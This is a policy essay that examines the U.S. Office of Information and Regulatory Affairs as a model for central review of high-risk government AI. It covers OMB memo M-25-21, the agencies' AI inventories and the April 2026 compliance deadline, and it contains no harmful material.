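# Centralized Review Offices as a Model for Government Oversight of High-Risk AI

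## How OIRA reviews federal rules

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) is a small office in the Executive Office of the U.S. President. Since 1981 it has checked federal rules before agencies issue them. This is called centralized review because one office examines the decisions of many separate agencies before those decisions take effect. OIRA is part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which also prepares the President's budget. A Senate-confirmed administrator leads OIRA, and about 45 career civil servants staff it, according to the Biden White House's web page *Information and Regulatory Affairs*. Some scholars have proposed a similar office to check high-risk artificial intelligence before government agencies use it, and whether that is a good idea depends a good deal on what OIRA does and how well it does it.

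### Rules, and the case for checking them

Congress usually passes a statute that gives an agency a task, such as limiting air pollution, and leaves the agency to fill in the details by issuing rules. A rule is an agency statement that applies generally, governs future conduct and has the force of law. The term covers a limit on what every power plant may emit, but not a decision on one plant's permit.

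Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act in 1946, after arguing for more than a decade over how to restrain the agencies it had created (Yeatman 2019, *Why Two Congressional OIRAs are Better Than One*). The act requires agencies to take public input on their rules and lets people challenge agency action in court. Under the usual procedure, called notice and comment, the agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and anyone may comment, in most cases for at least 60 days. The agency then considers the comments, revises the text and publishes a final rule. A court can strike the rule down if it goes beyond the statute or if the agency's record does not support it.

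That procedure does not require an agency to consult the President or other agencies whose work its rule may disrupt. Central review adds this consultation. Important rules usually go through it twice, once before the proposal and once before the final version. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises agencies on procedure, lists the official purposes of review in its 2013 statement *Improving the Timeliness of OIRA Regulatory Review*. Review should keep rules consistent with the law and the President's priorities, coordinate policy among agencies, and examine the economic analysis behind a rule. ACUS also quotes President Barack Obama, who wanted OIRA to provide a "dispassionate and analytical 'second opinion'" on agency actions.

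A federal appeals court made a similar argument in 1981. In *Sierra Club v. Costle*, the plaintiffs argued that White House and OMB staff had broken the law by meeting privately with officials about a pending rule. The court disagreed, reasoning that rules of this kind require officials to weigh costs, energy and the environment together, and that "single mission agencies do not always have the answers to complex regulatory problems" (quoted in Dudley, 2019, *OIRA Past and Future*).

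Two former OIRA administrators, Christopher DeMuth and Douglas Ginsburg, set out the theory of the office in *White House Review of Agency Rulemaking* (1986). The legal scholars Bagley and Revesz (2007) cite that article for what they call the harmonizing function of review: a central office makes rulemaking politically accountable, coordinates the agencies, sets sensible priorities among them and keeps their rules cost-effective. Supporters of review also gave it a checking function, curbing officials who push their own agency's narrow agenda too far. Checking gives the office a reason to prefer fewer rules, which coordination alone does not. Bagley and Revesz argue that review in the Reagan years did a lot of checking and little harmonizing, and that OMB's advocates openly described its main function as creating a "rebuttable presumption" against regulation, meaning that agencies had to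 overcome a default of not regulating.

### From Nixon to Clinton

Centralized review predates OIRA. Tozzi, a former OMB official who helped create the office, traces the groundwork to the Johnson administration, when the office of the Secretary of the Army began to review cost-benefit analyses from the Army Corps of Engineers (Tozzi 2019). In 1971, President Richard Nixon introduced what he called Quality of Life Review, which required agencies to send certain draft rules on the environment, health and safety to OMB with supporting analysis. OMB then circulated them to other agencies for comment. The program formally covered every agency that issued such rules, but according to observers whom Dudley cites, only the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was examined in practice, and its allies complained that OMB was stalling its work.

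President Gerald Ford kept these reviews and made agencies estimate the inflationary effect of their major proposals. During his presidency, Congress also set up the Council on Wage and Price Stability, whose economists criticized proposed rules publicly through the ordinary comment process. They could not stop a rule. James Miller, who led this work under Ford, later recalled that they could only file statements and embarrass agencies in the press. President Jimmy Carter ended Quality of Life Review but kept the economists, and he ordered agencies to analyze alternatives to a planned rule and choose the least burdensome one. By 1980 several bodies shared oversight. The Cato Institute's 1981 account, *Harnessing Regulation*, lists OMB, the wage and price council, an interagency review group, a Regulatory Council that looked for conflicts between rules, and a few of the President's closest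 advisers.

In December 1980, President Jimmy Carter signed the Paperwork Reduction Act over the objections of his own cabinet. The act created OIRA within OMB to approve the forms and reporting requirements that agencies impose on the public. OIRA gained the power to review rules two months later, when President Ronald Reagan issued Executive Order 12291 on February 17, 1981. The order required executive agencies to send OIRA all their proposed and final rules, and to regulate only where the potential benefits to society outweighed the potential costs. If OMB asked, an agency had to delay publication until the review was over. Although a statute established OIRA, its authority over rules still rests largely on presidential orders, which the next president can rescind.

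*Deregulation HQ*, a 1981 Cato Institute interview with the architects of the Reagan order, identifies two features that Carter's order lacked: a statement of economic principles and a way to settle disputes, since a presidential task force would take up any disagreement between an agency and OMB. Other observers of the time, whom Dudley quotes, saw no major departure in the text and attributed the difference to practice and philosophy. DeMuth's *Presidential Reform of the Regulatory State* (2020) traces the ideas behind the order to the public policy schools and think tanks of the 1970s.

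The order drew opposition in Congress, where opponents led by Representative John Dingell voted during Reagan's second term to cut off OIRA's funding. The settlement that followed required written procedures for contacts with outside interests and Senate confirmation of future administrators. In September 1993, President Bill Clinton replaced Reagan's orders with *Executive Order 12866*, which still governs review. It kept centralized review and the weighing of costs and benefits, but it limited review to the more important rules, set deadlines and required OIRA to disclose more of its work. The Congressional Research Service's 2005 report *Presidential Review of Agency Rulemaking* describes the new process as more selective and transparent, but as assuming no less presidential power over agencies than Reagan had claimed.

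Later presidents have amended the order but kept its basic structure. In 2025 President Donald Trump extended it to regulatory agencies historically independent of the White House, as OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) explains. His administration also told agencies to eliminate ten existing rules for each new one, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026). *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025), by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, quotes another memorandum that describes OIRA as a "partner in the deregulation agenda," with faster review for repeals. OIRA still acts as a check on agencies, but its part in deregulation is hard to reconcile with the idea of review as a dispassionate second opinion.

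### One draft rule under review

If EPA wants to limit a pollutant from power plants, its staff will work on the draft for a long time before OIRA formally receives it. By then, they may have asked the Department of Energy how the limit would affect the electricity supply, and OIRA may have heard of the plan from EPA or another White House office. In *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs*, his 2013 account of three years as administrator, Sunstein values these early talks because they settle many disagreements in advance. He adds that they may not take place for minor rules.

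The formal process begins when EPA sends OIRA a list of its planned rules and marks the ones it considers significant. A significant rule is one important enough to require review, for example because of its economic effect, because it conflicts with another agency's plans, or because it raises novel questions. OIRA then has ten working days to mark additional rules as significant. It can also waive review of a rule that EPA marked. OIRA makes the final decision on significance, which matters to agencies because they can issue a rule faster if it isn't labeled significant.

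For a significant rule, EPA next submits the draft text, an explanation of why the rule is necessary, and an assessment of its costs and benefits. For rules with the largest effects, the order also requires EPA to submit the underlying analysis, quantify costs and benefits as far as it can, and explain why it prefers its plan to other feasible ones, including plans that involve no regulation. Submission starts a review period that normally lasts 90 days, and OIRA adds the draft to a public list. For example, on May 21, OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) gave the title and stage of one Department of Agriculture rule, the date OIRA received it, and whether the law sets a deadline for it.

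Inside OIRA, the draft goes to a desk officer, an analyst who follows one or a few agencies. OIRA also sends it to other parts of the government with a stake in the rule. For the power plant rule, these would probably include the Department of Energy, the President's Council of Economic Advisers and, if there is a doubtful point of law, the Department of Justice. Sunstein considers this circulation central to the process. He calls OIRA an "information aggregator" and says that most of its daily work is helping agencies work through one another's concerns, and that cost-benefit analysis is the dominant issue in only a minority of reviews. This is an insider's view, and he concedes that it has "an impressionistic quality," but it is consistent with the order, which lists conflict between agencies as one of the things that review should prevent.

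People and organizations outside the federal government, such as power companies, environmental groups and states, may ask to meet with OIRA while it reviews the draft. Only the administrator or a chosen deputy may hear their views on the substance of the rule in person or by telephone. OIRA must invite EPA to any such meeting and record the contact in a public log.

The reviewers then send comments to EPA, which may accept them, propose different wording or refuse. Sunstein insists that agencies do refuse, and that drafts change only with the agency's assent. Many of the changes are technical, and often another agency suggested them. If OIRA's administrator cannot settle a dispute, it goes to the President, or to the Vice President acting at the President's request. Under the order, only the director of OMB, the head of EPA or the head of another agency with a significant interest can take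 a dispute to the President, so a company that dislikes the draft cannot. When talks run past the deadline, the agency generally asks for more time. Meanwhile, it may not publish the rule unless the law requires it to or the review period expires without OIRA returning the rule.

Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* sorts the endings of a review into four kinds:

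- Consistent without change: OIRA clears the draft, and the agency may publish the text that it submitted.
- Consistent with change: OIRA clears the draft after the agency has altered it during the review.
- Returned: OIRA sends the draft back for further consideration, with a public return letter that gives the reasons.
- Withdrawn: the agency takes the draft back, either for reasons of its own or because the reviewers encouraged it to.

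Most reviews end with the draft labeled "consistent with change." Of the 2,304 drafts that OIRA reviewed between January 2009 and August 2012, Sunstein counts about 76 percent in this category, 14 percent as "consistent without change" and 7 percent as withdrawn. "Consistent with change" covers changes of any size, from a corrected phrase to a different policy.

OIRA rarely returns rules to agencies. It says it may do so if the agency's analysis is inadequate, if the analysis does not justify the standard the agency chose, or if the rule conflicts with a statute, an executive order or the President's priorities. The return letter must cite the provision OIRA is relying on in the executive order governing review, and the agency head can object in writing. A return does not necessarily mean that OIRA opposes the rule. An agency that expects a return may prefer to rewrite the draft or withdraw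 it quietly, so a small number of returns does not prove that the office is passive.

If EPA's draft was a proposed rule and OIRA clears it, EPA publishes it, takes comments, writes the final version and sends that to OIRA for a second review. How strict OIRA is at either stage varies with the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking* describes OIRA as a "gatekeeper" for its first twelve years, a "counselor" under Clinton, and later a gatekeeper again.

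### Legal limits and standing complaints

OIRA cannot issue rules or override statutes. Congress gives agencies the power to make rules, and Executive Order 12866 expressly preserves their legal authority. If a statute tells EPA to set a limit based on health alone, OIRA cannot make EPA weigh costs against benefits in setting it. If a statute or a court sets a deadline for the rule, the review has to fit within it. Even under the stricter Reagan order, OIRA's *Revised June 13, 1986, Memorandum on Certain New Procedures* (1986) acknowledged that "the law governs" where the order and the law conflict.

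The Justice Department drew a similar line when it defended Reagan's order in 1981. According to the Congressional Research Service, its opinion held that the President may supervise how agencies make rules as long as the supervision conforms to legislation. Such supervision is easier to defend when it guides and limits an official's discretion than when it takes that discretion away entirely.

In practice, the line is hard to enforce. Executive Order 12866 creates no right to sue the government for violating it. Courts review the agency's rule and have tended not to address the reviewer's role. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Tyson*, the challengers argued that the workplace safety agency had deleted a critical portion of its rule on ethylene oxide, a toxic gas, at OMB's command. The court found that the record did not support the deletion, so it never reached the constitutional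 question about OMB's role. In a later case, EPA had dropped provisions after a White House council sided with OMB against it, and the court upheld the deletion because the record supported it. The Congressional Research Service infers that judges can do little about displacement once the agency has accepted it. When an agency head gives way to the White House, a court usually cannot distinguish the result from the agency head's own decision.

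Critics have complained about the review process since it began. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that academic and public interest observers have called it "slow," "opaque" and "lawless," among other things, yet every president since Reagan has tightened White House control over individual rules. Critics object to delay because a rule protects nobody while it is under review, and the science behind it can go out of date. They suspect capture, meaning that the office comes to serve the interests it should check, or some other narrow interest, because well-organized companies know how to reach it. They accuse reviewers of inconsistent standards, with tougher questions for rules that add protections than for rules that remove them. They also object to secrecy, since outsiders often cannot find out who changed a draft or why. Critics disagree about the office's influence. Some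 think it is too slight to improve many rules, while others think it is greater than an unelected reviewer should have over decisions that Congress gave to the agencies.

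## The case for a central AI review office, and the limits of the comparison

Despite these complaints, legal scholars have proposed OIRA, or an office like it, as a check on the government's own AI. Agencies use AI, for example, to select firms for investigation and to help decide benefit claims. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites an OMB inventory of 3,611 federal uses. Of these, 445 count as high-impact, OMB's term for AI that significantly affects rights, access to services, health, safety or critical infrastructure.

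### OIRA as the reviewer

*A Structural Solution to Mitigating Artificial Intelligence Bias in Administrative Agencies* (Gavoor and Teperdjian, 2021) proposes dividing oversight of agencies' AI between two White House offices. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress created in 1976 to advise the President on science, would set policy, including technical and anti-bias standards. OIRA would check the quality of what agencies adopt, using the risk-based approach of Executive Order 12866. Military and national security systems would be exempt. The President could set up this arrangement by executive order or memorandum, without waiting for Congress, which Gavoor and Teperdjian considered slow to act on technology.

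Supporters of central review make three arguments. First, nobody had a full account of what agencies were doing. A 2020 survey for the Administrative Conference (ACUS) found that nearly half of the agencies it covered had tried AI, but for 61 percent of the applications, the public documents had too little detail to show exactly what method the agency used. Second, bias is hard to remove. Amazon had a recruiting system that favored men. The company eliminated explicit mentions of gender, but the system kept inferring it from the wording of résumés, so Amazon abandoned the system. Third, an agency that has spent heavily on a system may press ahead despite warning signs. Central testing and comments from other agencies could reveal those signs. This last argument seems the strongest because it specifically supports having an outside reviewer. An agency could keep its own inventory and run its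 own bias tests, but it cannot easily correct for its attachment to a project.

Gavoor and Teperdjian chose OIRA for its experience. It has reviewed 500 to 700 significant rules a year since 1994, it oversees federal privacy policy, and it already discloses some of the changes it asks for. Given that volume, 445 high-impact uses might be manageable, although OIRA would still have to review the rules, and many of the uses would need more than one review. OIRA is weaker in technical expertise. Gavoor and Teperdjian accept that it would have to hire data scientists, computer scientists and engineers, and that OMB would need lawyers who specialize in AI. OIRA itself would mainly contribute its procedures and its standing with the agencies.

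The essay leaves many practical questions open, such as how long a review may take and what happens when an agency refuses to change a system. It also dismisses a separate AI oversight board as "unnecessary and superfluous" because Congress and the agencies' inspectors general already provide oversight. But both do much of their work after an agency has acted, so they are a weak substitute for a body that examines a system beforehand.

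### Other ways to check agencies' AI

ACUS's *Government by Algorithm* (2020), by David Freeman Engstrom and colleagues, included the board among its options and also contained the 2020 survey. According to ACUS (2020), the team canvassed 142 federal departments, agencies and sub-agencies and studied particular applications at seven of them.

The most modest option in the report is to adapt existing administrative law. Agencies would put some algorithms through notice and comment before using them, and courts would review more of the results. Suppose an enforcement tool estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that each firm has broken the law, and the agency investigates firms above 0.8. If the agency lowers the cutoff to 0.6, it will catch more violators but also investigate more innocent firms. The right cutoff depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and the public may have useful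 views on that. Expanding court review is harder because, under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Heckler v. Chaney*, judges generally do not review an agency's enforcement choices unless Congress has set guidelines for them. The report suggests relaxing that presumption.

An oversight board would be more ambitious. Technologists, lawyers and agency representatives would monitor and investigate agencies' AI and recommend changes, either inside each agency or from a new agency overseeing all the others. Much would depend on whether agencies needed the board's approval or only received its recommendations. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 practitioners in 2023, eight of whom described a board of this kind at their organization. Three of the boards had no power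 to make decisions, including the only government board, which met quarterly. Two reviewed only documentation. The two finance boards covered every model and approved by consensus. The sample is small, and the interviews are old for this field.

The report's remaining option is benchmarking. The Social Security Administration, for example, could switch off its Insight system for a random set of cases and have staff decide those cases without it. Because the cases are chosen at random, a systematic difference in outcomes probably comes from the tool and not from the kind of case. Gavoor and Teperdjian call this step "essential," partly because it keeps human staff in practice. However, human decisions are also a source of bias, which makes them an imperfect basis for comparison. Benchmarking is a testing method rather than an institution, and a central office could require it.

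Many governments rely on a person to check an algorithm's output. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveys 41 policies that call for such oversight and concludes that people cannot reliably provide it and that requiring it creates a false sense of security about flawed systems. He would instead make an agency justify a high-stakes algorithm in writing before adopting it. The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all, however accurate the algorithm. It would then weigh how much individual judgment the decision needs against how reliable the algorithm has proved in tests. If a decision needs a lot of judgment and the algorithm is unreliable, people would decide without it. If the agency plans to have staff oversee the algorithm, it would have to show that people can do so effectively, through experiments first with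 laypeople and then with practitioners.

The agency would then publish its justification, and the public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts does something similar for surveillance technology. City departments report on what they want to use, and the City Council accepts or rejects the proposal after a public meeting. For federal agencies, Green suggests a process like notice and comment. That is a much weaker check, because the agency makes the final decision itself. A central office could approve or reject the justification instead, though a White House office is much less open to the public than a city council.

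Two proposals from 2026 come closer to a central reviewer. Caputo wants an "AI analog to OIRA review" for systems that affect many people, weigh heavily in high-stakes decisions, or operate in sensitive areas such as immigration. OIRA or a new unit in OMB would review these systems, alongside auditors inside the agencies and outside auditors such as the Government Accountability Office. Each agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" on its AI, with the system's purpose, data, test results, known failures and changes, and the names of the responsible officials.

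*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) goes further, but only for policing. It calls for a pause on police use of general-purpose AI (models that can do many tasks) until methods exist for testing them on police work. One body would develop the evidence, decide when it is sufficient, and approve or suspend particular uses. It would have to be independent of vendors, the police, and the parts of government that have promised savings from AI. OMB would have trouble meeting that requirement because it directed agencies in 2025 to accelerate their use of AI.

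### Models change after approval

A published rule changes only when the agency amends it, and a significant amendment goes back through OIRA, but an AI system can change without an amendment or a new review. The ACUS report gives the example of a Securities and Exchange Commission tool that scans disclosure forms and learns from past referrals to the enforcement staff. Because the pool of referrals keeps growing, the version the agency uses may differ from the one the public commented on.

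Most test results probably survive a minor update, so the conclusion in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that approval of one version of a model "says nothing about its successors" is too strong if taken literally. A full review of every update would also leave agencies running old software. Caputo has a more workable solution, which is to require new steps only after a "material" change, such as one that alters how many disability claims the system approves, which factors drive its results, or how it treats different groups. The agency would then update its dossier, notify the public and explain the expected effect, which is less demanding than a new rulemaking.

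Agencies have a reason to describe an update to an AI system as minor, just as they have a reason to describe a rule as not significant. OIRA can overrule them on whether a rule is significant. An AI reviewer would need the same power over updates, along with a record of them so that it knows which to question.

A system can also go wrong while its model stays the same. Caputo gives the example of a model trained on disability claims from before the COVID-19 pandemic that then has to handle claims for long COVID. The law can also change, as Gavoor and Teperdjian point out. When the Supreme Court extended employment discrimination law to sexual orientation and gender identity in 2020, any system applying that law would have needed adjustment. In 2021 they could assume that every known federal system was built for a single task, but staff can now give a general-purpose model a new task by writing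 a new prompt. A reviewer therefore has to keep monitoring systems after approving them. OIRA's review of a rule ends at publication, so it offers little guidance on how to do this.

### Most AI uses face fewer outside checks

In addition to OIRA review, a rule usually faces public comment and possible court review. Agencies adopt most AI without public comment or court review. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) draws on work by the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron to describe the risk of "rulemaking by model iteration," in which an agency changes its policy by changing its model and leaves judges little or no record to review. People can usually appeal when an agency denies them a benefit, but the appeal tests one decision and may reveal little about the system behind it.

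The law is not entirely settled. The ACUS report suggests that an algorithm encoding legal principles and an agency's priorities might qualify as a rule, in which case the agency would have to take comments on it. According to *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a study of federal grant announcements, OMB policy also calls for some public consultation on high-impact AI, testing before use, and an impact assessment. But the agency that wants the system carries out these steps itself.

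If OIRA misses a mistake in a rule, a commenter or a judge may find it, but an AI reviewer may be the only outsider who ever examines a system. OIRA's practice of circulating proposals among agencies is worth copying, because another agency may have tried the same vendor's product, and the Justice Department may see a civil rights problem that the sponsoring agency overlooked. OIRA's secrecy is less suitable for AI review, which has no separate public record to make up for it. Green would have agencies publish their justifications before adopting a system. Caputo would make the dossier part of the administrative record, so that people could use its gaps to challenge a decision in court. Either change would let other people catch what an AI reviewer misses, as they can with OIRA.

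### Reviewers have to test AI, not just read about it

An OIRA desk officer can do much of the job by reading what the agency sends, but an AI reviewer can learn less that way. The ACUS report warns that even full access to a system's code and data may not explain its behavior, and that its own engineers may be unable to tell what drove a prediction. Caputo therefore asks for measured error rates, broken down by population and type of case, and for deliberate attempts to make the system fail. Green would also test the staff and the system together, because people often distrust accurate predictions and trust flawed ones too much.

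In one respect, though, AI is easier to review than a rule. EPA cannot try out a national pollution limit before issuing it, so the benefits in its analysis are forecasts. An agency can test an AI system for processing benefits claims on old cases, or alongside its human staff, before anyone's claim depends on it. If good tests exist, a reviewer can then ask for results instead of forecasts. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* argues that such tests do not yet exist for general-purpose AI in police work. OIRA can already return a proposal for inadequate analysis, which is a suitable response when evidence is missing.

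OIRA's requirement that agencies consider alternatives also carries over to AI. A reviewer of AI systems could ask why an agency needs a general-purpose model when a narrower tool, or its current staff, might do the work. The policing proposal includes a similar requirement that agencies should prefer narrow tools where they are viable and document the reasons when they are not.

The need for testing also changes the argument for having a central office. OIRA's defenders stress coordination and accountability to the President. For AI, the better argument may be that few people can design sound evaluations of these systems, and dozens of agencies cannot each hire them. If one office employs most of these experts, it may become the only body able to judge its own evaluations. The policing paper's remedy is to publish the methods and findings in enough detail for outsiders to check. Caputo's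 plan would rely more on separate auditors. He proposes that courts presume the technical side of a decision reasonable if an independent party has verified that the agency met a defined audit standard. A central office could also rely on verified audits and save its own testing for doubtful cases, but the quality of its reviews would then depend on the quality of the audits.

### Frontier models are private products

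Most of these proposals concern AI that the government itself uses. The comparison with OIRA is weakest for review of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because these are products that private companies want to sell. OIRA's power over agencies comes from the President's authority over executive officials, which does not extend to companies.

Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, looked for a law that would let the President compel companies to submit their models. Their best candidate was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows the government to direct private industry toward defense needs, but they concluded that compelled disclosure of a model does not fit neatly into any of its powers. They recommended voluntary testing for two or three weeks before release. An order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, also relies on voluntary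 review and gives the government up to 30 days, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The National Security Agency leads the classified testing that determines which models are covered, according to Lawfare.

Critics argued that the review soon stopped being voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto preapproval regime by the end of the month, after the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable and OpenAI had apparently limited GPT-5.6 to a few companies at the government's request. The Cato Institute (2026) objected in July that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

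In light of that objection, the part of OIRA's practice that matters most for private models is that agencies know in advance what OIRA expects and get reasons when it returns a rule. A company needs this more than an agency does, because an agency head can appeal to the President. Classified tests limit how much the government can publish, but they do not prevent it from explaining its decisions to a company.

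OIRA's rules on outside contacts are harder to transfer because they treat companies as outsiders. In frontier AI review, the company is the party under review and holds most of the evidence, so the reviewer has to deal with the company constantly, and the risk of capture is greater.

Licensing may be a better precedent. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first notify the government of planned frontier training runs, later submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually need government approval, as companies already do for rocket launches. This would need a clear legal basis, which an executive order can give OIRA but probably cannot give a regulator of private companies.

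The government has simpler leverage over the models it buys. Caputo recommends contracts that guarantee audit rights and access to data, and an agency could also require notice of updates. A central office could make such terms standard across the government without new legislation. But they would bind only vendors that want the government's business, and would not stop a company from releasing the same model to everyone else.

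## How governments check high-risk AI now

OMB writes the rules for US agencies' use of AI, and each agency applies them to its own systems. No outside office has to approve a system before an agency uses it. By contrast, federal officials began examining private companies' frontier models before release in 2026, but they have not published the rules they follow.

### Agencies classify their own AI

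*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), an OMB memorandum known as M-25-21, sets the rules for agencies. It replaced memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Biden administration had issued a year earlier. The Biden memo required each agency to name a Chief AI Officer and to apply minimum safeguards to AI that affects people's rights or safety. The Trump administration kept both requirements but changed the test for when the safeguards apply.

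The Biden rules required agencies to apply the safeguards to AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). M-25-21 requires them only for high-impact AI, which it defines as AI whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, access to public services, or health and safety.

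OMB lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals seeking to enter the country, deciding benefit claims and detecting benefit fraud. If an official thinks a use in one of these categories does not meet the definition, they explain why in writing and notify the Chief AI Officer. The Chief AI Officer has to show OMB the explanation only if OMB asks for it.

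Suppose an agency buys a tool that flags benefit claims for possible fraud. Fraud detection is on the list, so the agency should presume that the tool is high-impact. But if an investigator examines every flagged claim before anyone loses a payment, an official could argue that the investigator's judgment, not the flag, is the principal basis for the decision, which would make the safeguards optional. This argument does not always succeed, because under the memo AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. But nobody outside the agency has to agree with the official, whereas OIRA can overrule an agency on whether a rule is significant.

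FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* cites two researchers who criticize the test. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, calls the definition "extremely narrow." Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, points out that AI usually informs a person who then decides, so it is hard to tell whether the output was the principal basis for the decision. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI played any part in the decision. Her test is clearer, but it would also cover a search tool that helps a caseworker find an old letter. An agency applying it would need lighter safeguards for minor uses, or many more staff to apply the full ones.

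### What a high-impact label requires

An agency has to do seven things for each high-impact use:

- Test the system before using it, in a way that reflects the results expected in practice.
- Write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs, and possible effects on privacy and civil rights.
- Monitor the system for harm and for changes in how it performs.
- Train the staff who operate it.
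- Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
- Give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
- Let users and the public submit feedback.

The testing requirement allows for vendors that keep their models secret. An agency without access to the code, model or data can query the system and study its answers, or send the vendor test data and receive the results. These options matter because contractors were involved in 72 percent of the deployed uses for which agencies reported who built the system, according to Brookings. Querying a system is a real but incomplete test, and if the vendor runs the test, the agency also has to trust the vendor's account of it.

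The impact assessment includes a review that is the closest equivalent to OIRA's second opinion. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reads the assessment and records any concerns or gaps. Those comments go to the official responsible for accepting the risk, who signs. The reviewer works for the same agency and cannot block the system. OMB also tells agencies to let trained officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level," so the official who signs may be quite close to the project.

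M-25-21 also requires the impact assessment to explain when the agency will reassess a system after a "significant modification," meaning a change to the system or its use that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. This resembles Caputo's proposal to require new steps after a material change, but under M-25-21 the agency itself decides whether a change counts as significant.

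If a high-impact use does not meet the requirements, the agency must safely stop using the AI or obtain a waiver. The Chief AI Officer can waive one or more requirements for a particular system after finding, in writing, that meeting them would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power and must confirm each waiver every year. Within 30 days of granting one, the officer reports the justification and evidence to OMB, and the agency publishes a summary. OMB therefore learns of a waiver after it is granted, whereas OIRA sees a draft rule before the agency can issue it.

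Some uses never reach this stage. Limited pilots are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, although the agency should still apply the safeguards and let people opt out where possible. The safeguards do not apply to intelligence agencies, and the memo does not cover AI in national security systems.

OMB expects Chief AI Officers both to promote AI in their agencies and to see that risky uses are safe, and these two jobs can conflict. M-25-21 instructs agencies to "cut down on bureaucratic bottlenecks" and to treat governance as a means of innovation. An officer who has spent a year persuading an agency to adopt a system is in a poor position to stop it. But making one senior official personally responsible for waivers gives Congress and the press someone to question, and that official knows the agency's work better than a White House reviewer would. Large agencies must also have an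 AI governance board chaired by a deputy secretary or equivalent. OMB convenes a council of Chief AI Officers, which coordinates and shares templates and technical resources but does not approve uses.

### What the inventories show

Every agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must publish an inventory of its AI at least once a year. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), OMB lets agencies report certain widely used commercial products in consolidated form and asks for information about waivers.

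The 2025 figures of 3,611 uses and 445 high-impact uses come from these inventories, which are less reliable as a measure of growth. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105 percent over a 2024 count of 1,757, while Brookings gives 69 percent over a count of roughly 2,100. Some of the growth comes from fuller reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that its use of AI had not changed much. The agency had begun listing research projects it previously left out.

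The change in the test had a smaller effect than its critics might have expected. In 2024, agencies placed 351 uses, or 16.5 percent of the total, in the Biden administration's higher-risk categories. In 2025, they classified 445 uses as high-impact, or 12.3 percent of a larger total. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Of these, 175 moved from the higher-risk categories to high-impact, 32 lost their higher-risk status, and eight gained it for the first time.

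The 32 downgraded uses still deserve attention. Nine are law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and the 32 include machine learning that helps FBI field offices sort threats. If such a system ranks a real threat too low, an agent may look at it late or not at all, even though the system makes no formal decision. For more than half of the 32, agencies justified the downgrade by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

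Agencies also listed 110 uses that fell into a presumed high-impact category but that they judged not to be high-impact, about one for every four they did label high-impact. Many of these judgments may be correct, since the categories are broad enough to include minor tools. But a central reviewer would want to look at this group in particular, and under M-25-21 OMB sees an agency's reasoning only in a public summary or on request.

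Brookings also found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies began publishing these inventories in January 2026, before the safeguards became compulsory, so the gaps do not prove that agencies broke the rules. An agency can also test a system without reporting the test, which outsiders would find hard to distinguish from not testing at all.

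### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put the safeguards in place or stop using the AI. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters contacted 28 agencies and compared their answers with their inventories. The results were mixed:

| Agency | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or returned them to development |
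| Labor | Reported no active uses that broke the rules, and listed one high-impact use |
| NASA | Said that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use, and gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabeled a records system as not high-impact, and had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
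| Energy | Relabeled both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| General Services Administration | Said it had not needed to stop any use, but did not sort its inventory by risk |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Posted no updated inventory and did not answer FedScoop |

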